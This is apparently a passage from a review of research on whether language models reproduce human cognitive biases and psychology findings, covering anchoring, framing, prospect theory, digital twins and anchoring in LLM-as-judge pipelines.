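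If every answer is identical, the standard deviation is zero and d cannot be calculated. This happened in 6 of Park and colleagues' 14 studies, although they used the default temperature of 1.0 and about 1,000 runs per study. For example, GPT-3.5 preferred a film star's kiss to $50 in all 1,040 runs. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers matters of taste as if they were exam questions. But some of these answers depended on the order of the options. When asked to describe its politics, GPT-3.5 almost always chose the last option, which was strongly conservative in the original list (99.6% of runs) and strongly liberal when Park and colleagues reversed it (99.3%).

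Researchers often try to restore variety by giving each run a different persona. In pilot results from Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, personas with demographic and psychological traits made the variance of answers 2.4 times as large. But when Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random combinations of age, race, religion and education, the model still answered in all 982 runs that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others.

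At least one newer model has produced effects about as large as those in people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI-generated credibility label. They measured the label's effect by partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to 0, so all the variation in GPT-5.2's answers came from the personas, headlines and labels in the prompts. This is only one experiment, and GPT-5.2 might well exaggerate other effects.

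### Simulated individuals and judgment biases

Reproduction rates drop when the effect is an error of judgment. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested 16 such effects with digital twins, models that each answer as one particular person after receiving that person's answers to earlier survey questions. Eleven experiments compared separate groups, and in the other five each participant saw every version. Zhang and Ma counted an effect as reproduced if the twins' results matched those of the real people they represented, regardless of what the original study found. This tests resemblance to people more directly than comparing models with published results does.

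DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 reproduced 7 each, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b reproduced 6 each, and Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced 5. Model age doesn't explain the spread, since recent models had both the highest and lowest counts.

The twins often failed to show a human bias because they gave the right answer. In a test of probability matching, if 70% of the cards in a deck are red, the best strategy is to guess red every time, but many people guess red on only about 70% of the cards. All of the models chose the best strategy, compared with 30% of people. Correct answers don't explain all of the missing biases. People tend to see risky technologies and activities as less beneficial, but the twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max rated the riskier ones as more beneficial.

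The twins' overall accuracy of 68 to 72% is weak evidence that they reproduced differences between individuals, because a twin can score well by giving the most common answer. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and the real person's was mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks it was no better than chance.

Much of the gap between these counts and the 73 to 81% reported by Cui and colleagues is probably due to differences in the kind of effect tested. Scenario experiments often ask for an attitude or an impression, and a model can reproduce the result if it has learned what people usually think, but to reproduce a judgment bias it has to give a worse answer than it is able to give.

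### Two large batteries of bias tests

Two projects wrote new tests for many biases at once instead of reusing published experiments. Malberg and colleagues, whose telecommunications manager example appeared earlier, tested 30 biases in 20 models from eight developers, all released by 2024. They ranked the 188 biases in a chart by how many management publications mention each one, took the top 30, and replaced three that they couldn't test and two duplicates. GPT-4o filled in the details of 200 management scenarios, each with five tests per bias, for a total of 30,000 tests. A manual check of 300 tests found flaws in three.

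All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models, though a bias needed to appear in only a few to count. The selection also favors well-known biases, and a bias can be well known among management scholars without having replicated well in people.

The scoring makes it risky to rank biases by strength. Malberg and colleagues' formula usually divides the difference between two answers by the larger one, so changing a budget allocation from 0% to 10% gets the largest possible score of 1, the same as changing it from 0% to 100%. A change from 50% to 60% scores only 0.17. A bias's average score therefore depends heavily on the models' starting answers.

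*The Bias is in the Details* covers fewer biases but more models. Knipper and colleagues tested eight biases in 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were current in early 2025. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled in each one 25 ways, and presented every scenario at five levels of detail. Some models ran at several temperatures, bringing the total to almost 2.9 million answers. The models answered in their own words, and a program inferred each choice from which option the answer mentioned and how positive the surrounding words were. The figures below are averages over the models and the five levels of detail.

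| Bias | What counts as a biased answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Guessing someone's job from their clothes | 53% |
| Framing | Preferring the option with the more positive wording | 47% |
| Overattribution | Blaming a person's character and ignoring the situation | 43% |
| Prospect theory | Refusing a good gamble because of a possible loss | 40% |
| Interpretation | Reading an ambiguous event as good or bad | 39% |
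| Anchoring | Staying too close to a number in the question | 37% |
| Availability | Judging a risk by a vivid story | 17% |
| Confirmation | Sticking with the first explanation | 12% |

The models' average rate of biased answers across all eight biases ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer in fewer than 1% of confirmation tests but in 47% of representativeness tests.

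This ranking needs much caution because the percentages have no baseline. In one framing question, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. A model that picked at random would look biased half of the time, so 47% may reflect a lot of guessing, especially among the smaller models.

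Representativeness ranks first partly because a sensible answer is counted as biased. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are standing together, one in overalls and boots and the other in a dress shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to guess that the person in the shirt is the therapist, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so Bayes' rule favours that guess.

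### Models compared with doctors

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in *NEJM AI*. For each of ten biases, they wrote two versions of a clinical case with the same medical facts but different wording. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both from 2023, answered as 500 simulated clinicians with different specialties, experience and locations.

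GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among doctors in earlier research. The order of the facts also affected which diagnoses GPT-4 listed. It always included a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but did so only 26% of the time when the case opened with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

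The exception was base-rate neglect, where people ignore how common a disease is when they interpret a test result. GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly 94% of the time for a common disease and 93% for a rare one. Doctors are known to struggle with such problems.

Gemini, by contrast, showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and it was less likely to order a test when the case included pressure to do so, the reverse of the expected bias. GPT-4's larger framing effect is therefore weak evidence about language models in general. The comparison with doctors is also rough, because the human figure comes from earlier studies with a similar case. The 500 personas are not much like 500 doctors, since none of their characteristics significantly affected how biased the answers were.

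### Do models reproduce people or the published literature?

Models learn from ordinary people's writing and from psychology papers. Both sources usually predict the same result, so reproducing a published effect doesn't show which source the model learned it from. Testing effects that failed to replicate in humans can help distinguish the two, because a model that resembles people should not show these effects, while a model that has learned what papers report should.

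Park and colleagues ran the first broad test of this kind, using GPT-3.5, a model now of historical interest. They could analyse eight of the Many Labs 2 effects. Four of these had replicated in people, and GPT-3.5 reproduced two of them. Of the four that had not replicated, it reproduced one, the claim that the parent with more extreme qualities is more likely both to win and to lose custody. This effect was very large in GPT-3.5 (d = 2.11), whereas people in Many Labs 2 had shown a slight reversal.

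Saynova and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. The table compares people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both at a temperature of 1.0. The figures are Cohen's d, where positive values match the direction of the original finding and "ns" means not significant. The first four effects replicated in people and the last three did not.

| Effect | People, original | People, Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
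|---|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus (traffic ticket) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Harmful side effects seem intentional | 1.45 | 1.75 | Identical answers | 10.39 |
| Cheaper gift seems more generous | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 | −8.69 |
| Tempting fate | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 | −0.17 |
| Emotional prizes gain appeal when unlikely | 0.74 | −0.08 | Identical answers | 0.37 |
| Orderly events encourage goal pursuit | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 (ns) | 0.10 |
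| Choosing versus rejecting | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 | −15.73 (ns) |

At this temperature, GPT-4o reproduced only two of six effects that had held up in people, but also reproduced three that had failed. The third of these, which is not in the table, is a supposed link between being easily disgusted and disapproving of gay couples. The film star's kiss was supposed to become more attractive relative to $50 when both prizes were unlikely. GPT-4o showed this effect at all three temperatures that Saynova and colleagues tried, although in thousands of people the effect had been slightly reversed. At a temperature of 0.5, however, GPT-4o reproduced four of seven effects that had held up and only one that had failed, the kiss.

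The small models' results matched the published literature less closely. Llama 3 8B reproduced one failed effect, the link with disgust, at a temperature of 0.5 and none at the other three temperatures. It reproduced at most half of the effects that had held up. It may have memorized fewer papers than GPT-4o, or it may respond less to experimental manipulations of any kind.

Saynova and colleagues suggest that models could help to pick out doubtful findings before anyone pays for a human replication. They measure performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of effects reproduced by the model that had also held up in people) and recall (the share of effects that had held up in people that the model also reproduced). Mistral had the best headline score, 0.77, but predicting that every effect would replicate would score 0.78, because 9 of the 14 effects had held up.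 Mistral's precision is more encouraging, since five of the six effects it reproduced in that run had also held up in people. A model's failure to reproduce an effect was a much weaker guide to whether the effect had held up.

Wong and Maier's pilot results are less favourable to the models. With personas, the models agreed with Many Labs 2 on 55.6% of the effects that had held up in people and 14.3% of those that had failed. Without personas, they agreed on 16.7% and 0%. The number of studies must be very small, since 14.3% is one in seven. A model that disagreed about a failed effect didn't necessarily copy the original finding, because it could have produced an effect in either direction.

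The limited evidence suggests that models pick up some published claims that aren't true of people, and miss or reverse many effects that are. Simply copying published results would not explain why GPT-4o judged the coat more generous than the scarf. In fields where few findings have been retested in people, a high reproduction rate is hard to interpret. Yeykelis and colleagues cite a project in which only two of ten influential studies of sensory marketing replicated. Their 76% reproduction rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could mean that the model resembles consumers, or that it is good at predicting what a marketing journal would publish.

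Tests on new material help a little to separate the two explanations, but the results are mixed. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) reviews a study in which GPT-3 solved classic judgment puzzles roughly correctly but did drastically worse after minor changes to them, as memorization would predict. It also describes a test of 18 biases in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved much the same on the standard problems and on new ones about managing a business. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that models' and people's answers diverged on reworded questions, even with CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. A bias that appears in both the famous version of a problem and a new one is therefore much better evidence of transfer than a bias found in the famous version alone,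 provided that people also show it in both.

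## Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is easy to test on new material because a test needs only a quantity that people are unsure about and a number to show them first. It is among the most dependable effects in research on humans, with an effect size (d) above 1 on all four questions in Many Labs 1. Language models show it too, but researchers disagree about whether more capable models are less susceptible. Much of the disagreement is about whether the number was really irrelevant.

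### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment from the starting number, and they found the same pattern when people produced that number themselves. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, so those who saw the descending order started from a higher number.

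The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed another explanation in 1997, which Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. Someone asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords will think of reasons why the number might be around 2,500. Those reasons are still in mind when the person makes an estimate, so the estimate ends up close to the anchor without any adjustment.

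People may also take the number as a hint. This can't explain the original experiment, where participants watched the wheel spin, but it probably contributes when the number seems to come from someone who knows. In Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher's study of anchoring in an online prediction game, players responded more strongly to another person's prediction than to a related fact, according to *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024).

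These mechanisms could all operate at once, but they suggest different remedies. More effort should help if people adjust too little from the number, and making the number obviously random should help if they treat it as a hint. Awareness of the bias alone seems to do little. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of property appraisals in which knowing about anchoring did not weaken it.

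### The anchoring index

In 1995, Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced a measure of how far estimates follow the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. In the wheel experiment, it was (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Unlike Cohen's d, the index does not grow when answers become more alike, so it compares people and models more fairly. Bose uses 0.49 as the human benchmark, Huang and colleagues put typical human results between 0.4 and 0.6, and Yasseri and Reher's players had an index of 0.61.

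For quantities that vary by large factors, it makes more sense to compare ratios than differences. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* therefore uses natural logarithms:

log anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7, which are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. If the estimates are 110 and 95, the index is ln(110/95) / ln(150/66.7) = 0.147 / 0.811, or about 0.18. The original formula gives the same result here, but the two formulas give different results when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 50 and 200, the original index is 0.15 and the logarithmic one is 0.30.

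Neither version measures accuracy. A model that answers 300 after both anchors has an index of 0, even though its answer is three times the correct value.

### Do more capable models anchor less?

Lou and Sun gave 62 of Yasseri and Reher's questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each question asked for a prediction, such as the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon, and came with a first hint, such as the temperature a week earlier. A second hint was either low or high. On the 54 questions with a relevant first hint, the answers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved in the opposite direction to the second hint in 2 of 108 comparisons, while GPT-3.5's did so in 9 of 54. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45.

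Lou and Sun conclude that stronger models are more consistently biased, but part of this consistency is just a lack of random variation in their answers. With only the first hint, GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually gave almost the same answer 30 times in a row. The second hints were also quite relevant to the questions. Some were facts, such as the previous week's highest or lowest share price, and on most of those questions GPT-4o's average answer moved by less than a quarter of the gap between the two hints. Others were predictions by a named person, and on 8 of those 12 questions its average answer moved by more than 85% of the gap.

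It is reasonable to give some weight to another person's prediction, though rarely that much. But the models still relied on the prediction when Lou and Sun told them to ignore it, which is harder to defend. On one question the two predictions were 16 apart, and GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 apart without this instruction and 15.6 apart with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for a review of the answer didn't help much either. Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once brought its answer close to the one it gave with neither, but only when the predictions lay on either side of that answer, as one would expect if the model averages the numbers it is given.

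Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and the least in reasoning models. They wrote 100 questions, called SynAnchors, and tested 11 models. On 60 questions, the model first classified the answer as higher or lower than the anchor and then gave an estimate. The other 40 opened with an unrelated number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. They counted a model as anchored on a question if the anchor had a statistically significant effect above a minimum size. The smallest model was anchored on 60.5% of questions, GPT-4o on 27.3%, DeepSeek-R1 on 25% and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode on 22%.

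The reasoning models therefore beat GPT-4o by only two to five percentage points, and the models differ in many other ways besides reasoning. Huang and colleagues also ignored direction in their scoring. They took the absolute value of the index, and on the slot-machine questions they counted any large change in the answer, even one away from the anchor. People may not reliably show this second kind of anchoring, since digits in a product's name had no measurable effect on them in Many Labs 2.

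Takenami and colleagues have a cleaner comparison because they tested both a reasoning model, QwQ, and the model it was built from, Qwen2.5. Two models negotiated the price of items from online classified ads, 322 times in each condition. In one condition, the researchers instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. This raised the final price by about 29% of the distance between the buyer's and seller's targets when the buyer was Qwen2.5, and by about 18% when it was QwQ. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o, with increases of 28% and 27% respectively. o1 did better only when the prompt revealed the seller's tactic, which cut the increase to 14% for o1 and 22% for GPT-4o.

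An opening offer also carries information about what the seller will accept, so these results partly measure bargaining skill. Evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is mixed at best. Kraishan found that anchoring was the only one of six biases that ran in the same direction as in humans, and that additional reasoning did not reduce it.

### When the model already knows the answer

These results conflict less if anchors have no effect on questions a model can already answer. Bose found this pattern in gpt-oss-120B. On general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0 in all six combinations of persona and prompt wording. On questions about invented commodities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. People usually score in between because they have a rough idea of the answer. Bose did not include questions that the model could only partly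 answer, which would make its behaviour easiest to compare with people's.

Knowledge could explain some of the disagreement about stronger models. Lou and Sun used questions worded as predictions about past events, but many asked for details that even a strong model is unlikely to have memorized, such as the temperature in Ottawa on one afternoon. Huang and colleagues asked many factual questions and tried to pick ones that models would not know. But larger models remember more obscure facts, so some of their apparent resistance to anchors may come from already knowing the answers.

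A model's susceptibility to anchoring seems to depend on its confidence, which is not quite the same as its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes earlier work by two of its authors in which confident models could resist anchors even when wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when right.

How much weight an informative number deserves depends on how unsure the model is. Suppose a model combines its own estimate with the anchor:

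final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

The anchoring index is then equal to w. If the two numbers have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight is

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the typical error of the model's own estimate and τ is the typical error of the anchor. If σ is 20 and τ is 40, w is 400 / 2,000, or 0.2. A model that knows the answer has a σ near 0 and should ignore the anchor. A model that knows nothing about an invented commodity has an enormous σ, so an index close to 1 may be sensible. For a random number, the right weight is 0 however unsure the model is.

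The clearest evidence of bias comes from numbers that the prompt describes as random. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95 for such numbers, while the estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved. GPT-6.1 Sol knew many of the answers in a preliminary test, so its result is weak evidence of how it would respond to a random number when it is unsure. A crowd's forecast is a different kind of anchor because it often deserves more weight than the model's own estimate.

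### How the anchor affects the model's computation

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) calculated the probability that six small, older models gave to every answer from 0% to 100% on questions like the one about African countries. The probability-weighted average answer was usually higher after a high anchor than after a low one.

Valencia-Clavijo estimated the anchor's own contribution by dividing the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor number. The first three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average change in the log-probability of an answer when the anchor is added to each combination. This value did not always change in the direction that the shift in answers would suggest, so a model's answer can move toward the anchor even if the anchor's measured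 contribution does not grow.

This method uses only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. Huang and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B by swapping internal values between runs. They found that words related to the anchor mattered mainly in the layers before the middle of the network, but they tested only ten questions.

Owusu and colleagues ran a larger test on Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose among nine numerical answers to each of 100 questions. Each question came after a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and included either a number or a string of Xs. Seeing the number shifted the average answer toward it by 2% to 20% of the range of options. To find the internal connections responsible, they ran the version with the Xs and replaced the values on most connections with values from the version with the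 number. When certain connections kept their original values, the model favoured the correct answer over the anchor almost as much as if it had never seen the number, so those connections must be responsible for much of the effect.

High and low anchors involved nearly the same layers within each model. These layers were fairly early in the Llama models but in the middle or later in the Qwen models, so the early effect that Huang and colleagues saw in a Llama model may not be typical. These results show that an irrelevant number can directly change how a model ranks the answers, but they don't establish whether models anchor for the same reasons as people.

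### AI judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade the work of other AI systems. If a text fails, another model revises it and the judge grades it again, sometimes with the earlier score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one.

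The experiment used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models graded every text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second condition also described the text as a revision. The third added an attempt number and a previous score, drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The texts never changed, so the previous score contained no information about their quality, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. Each model graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 attempted evaluations.

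The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

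The drop in score was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 0.05 points for code review and around 0.3 points for the other kinds of text. All eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may behave differently.

This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. A more distant anchor should shift the new score more, so the judge may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before. On a summarization text, however, GPT-4.1's new score rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27. Every prompt that showed an earlier score also gave an attempt number,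 and the score was always a failing one, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations or show whether a high earlier score would make judges too generous.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on that summarization text. With neither remedy, showing GPT-4.1 the earlier score and attempt number lowered its grade by 0.43 points. Asking the judge to analyse each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. Telling it to disregard earlier scores left a drop of 0.46, but the drop no longer depended on how high the earlier score was. This instruction apparently stopped the judge from anchoring on the number, but not from giving a lower grade to a text that had already been rejected.

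The warning worked better on real data from a company that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 reviewed 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly, once without a label and once with a wrong label that the researchers had assigned. The wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label, although a few answers still switched to that label. GPT-4.1 also reviewed 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. It labelled 21.6% of them correctly when it did not see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did.

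Every label Kapetanovic and colleagues showed was wrong, so we can't tell from these figures whether showing the label would hurt overall. The original classifier was right about half of the time, and its correct labels might have helped GPT-4.1 with other messages.

Model judges can also anchor on numbers in the material they score. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports that numbers from 0 to 10 placed in images explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in the scores that six vision-language models gave.

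When graders in a chain can see earlier scores, one unlucky rejection can lead to several. Suppose a judge would accept a text 60% of the time, and seeing an earlier rejection lowers that chance by 14.4 percentage points, the average drop for GPT-4.1. The chance that the unchanged text fails three times in a row is then 0.40 × 0.544 × 0.544, or about 12%. Without the visible history, the chance would be 0.40³, or about 6%. Someone reading the log might mistake the three rejections for independent opinions.

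Hiding earlier scores from each new judge is the simplest protection against anchoring, and so far it has been more dependable than warnings. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores sometimes helps human raters whose individual scores are noisy, but a developer can get much of that benefit by collecting the scores separately and averaging them.

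## Framing and loss aversion

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are described in different words. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, officials expect a disease to kill 600 people and must choose between two programs. The first will save 200 people for certain. The second has a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone and a 2-in-3 chance of saving nobody. About 72% of participants chose the sure program. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second offered a 1-in-3 chance that nobody would die and a 2-in-3 chance that everyone would. Only 22% of them chose the sure program, although its outcome was the same.

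An earlier pair of questions, from 1979, does the same with money. In the first, participants imagine that they have received 1,000 and choose between a sure 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. In the second, they imagine that they have received 2,000 and choose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first question (84%) and the gamble in the second (69%). But in both questions, the sure option leaves them with 1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000. Under expected utility theory, the usual normative standard for risky choices, only the final amounts matter, so either option is acceptable but people should choose the same one in both questions.

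### The prospect theory value function

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to explain such choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final amounts:

value of gaining x = x^α

value of losing x = −λ × x^β

Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates, from 1992, were 0.88 for α and β and 2.25 for λ. Because α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A gain of 500 has a value of 237 and a gain of 1,000 only 437, so a 50% chance of 1,000 is worth about 218 and the sure 500 is better. For losses, the sure 500 has a value of −534 and the gamble −491, so the gamble is better. (The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which make both preferences somewhat stronger here.)

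λ multiplies both of the loss values, so it has no influence on which option is better. The switch between the two questions therefore has nothing to do with loss aversion, the idea that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. With the estimates above, a person would accept a coin toss that could lose $100 only if it could also win about $251. With a λ of 1, anything over $100 would do. A model can thus show a strong framing effect and no loss aversion, or the other way round.

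### How well the effects hold up in people

Gain-loss framing is among the better-supported findings on human judgment. It replicated in Many Labs 1, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 1998 meta-analysis that found a reliable effect whose size depends on the task's design. Part of the effect may come from ambiguous wording. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people can read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions of the disease problem are not quite equivalent.

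The choice patterns behind prospect theory have also held up. In 2020, a team led by Kai Ruggeri published a replication of the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The original results replicated on 94% of the questions, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and 12 of 13 theoretical contrasts held. The strength of the patterns varied between countries.

Loss aversion is more controversial. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not support a general rule that losses affect people more than gains, and that inertia explains many of the supposed examples. Eyal Ert and Ido Erev had already found that loss aversion was more likely under certain conditions, such as when the stakes were high or experimenters presented a safe option as the status quo. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart made it disappear or reverse by changing the range of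 gains and losses that participants saw.

A meta-analysis of 607 published estimates put the average loss-aversion coefficient, λ, at about 1.96. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) gives a range of 1.8 to 2.7, depending on the setting and the method. These results suggest that the average participant in a standard experiment is loss averse, but that λ is not a fixed constant of human nature. A language model with a λ of 1 differs from the typical human result, but people in some experiments behave the same way.

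### Larger models that choose more like people

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues asked twelve models 16 classic questions. Six concern preferences, including the pair about 1,000 and 2,000, and ten concern beliefs, such as how to combine a base rate with new evidence. Each model answered each question 100 times. The table covers the largest recent model from each of four developers, and counts a question only if one type of answer made up significantly more than half of the responses.

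| Model | Released | Preference questions answered like people | Preference questions answered rationally | Belief questions answered rationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Across the four developers, newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Among the older models, Claude 2 answered only one preference question as people do, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions rationally. Larger models gave fewer rational answers about preferences than smaller ones, but the corresponding increase in human-like answers was not significant. In a task with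 share-price charts, the larger models' investments depended more on the visually striking parts of a chart, as people's do.

On the pair of questions about 1,000 and 2,000, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the human pattern in all 100 responses, even though both questions were in the same prompt. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option for both questions in all 100 responses. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option twice as rational. They classify gambling twice as "other", although it is just as consistent.

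Memorizing these famous questions could produce both halves of the result. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but for the 1979 questions they usually report what most people chose. A model that recalled such texts would look rational about beliefs and human about preferences. One attempt to remove the biases fits this account. When Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of the 1979 paper and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers to the three questions based on prospect theory fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. A four-step guide to calculating expected utility had no clear effect. A single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the rate of rational preference answers by 4.3 points.

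### Kraishan's reversed scores

Kraishan reached nearly the opposite result in October 2026. He tested seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on six biases. He used five vignettes per bias from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. Positive scores are supposed to indicate a bias in the same direction as in humans.

| Bias | Average signed score | 95% interval |
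|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Only anchoring and framing were significant at the vignette level after a correction for testing six biases. Loss aversion had the largest score but also by far the widest interval.

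The two studies test slightly different kinds of framing. In the 1979 pair, the choice is between a sure thing and a gamble. In the benchmark's framing vignettes, a manager rates something on a 7-point scale after reading a percentage framed positively or negatively, such as a success rate or the corresponding failure rate. But this difference can't explain a reversal, because people show an effect in both kinds of task and rate things more favourably when the wording is positive.

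### Do newer models behave differently?

Kraishan notes that his models are newer than those in earlier studies, but model age probably doesn't explain the reversed framing effect, because other recent tests don't show it. Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models, including three from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick). Their scenarios included a version of the disease problem, and all six models chose the safe option less often when the text described losses. Nearly all of the change came from the loss wording. With gain wording, the models chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time.

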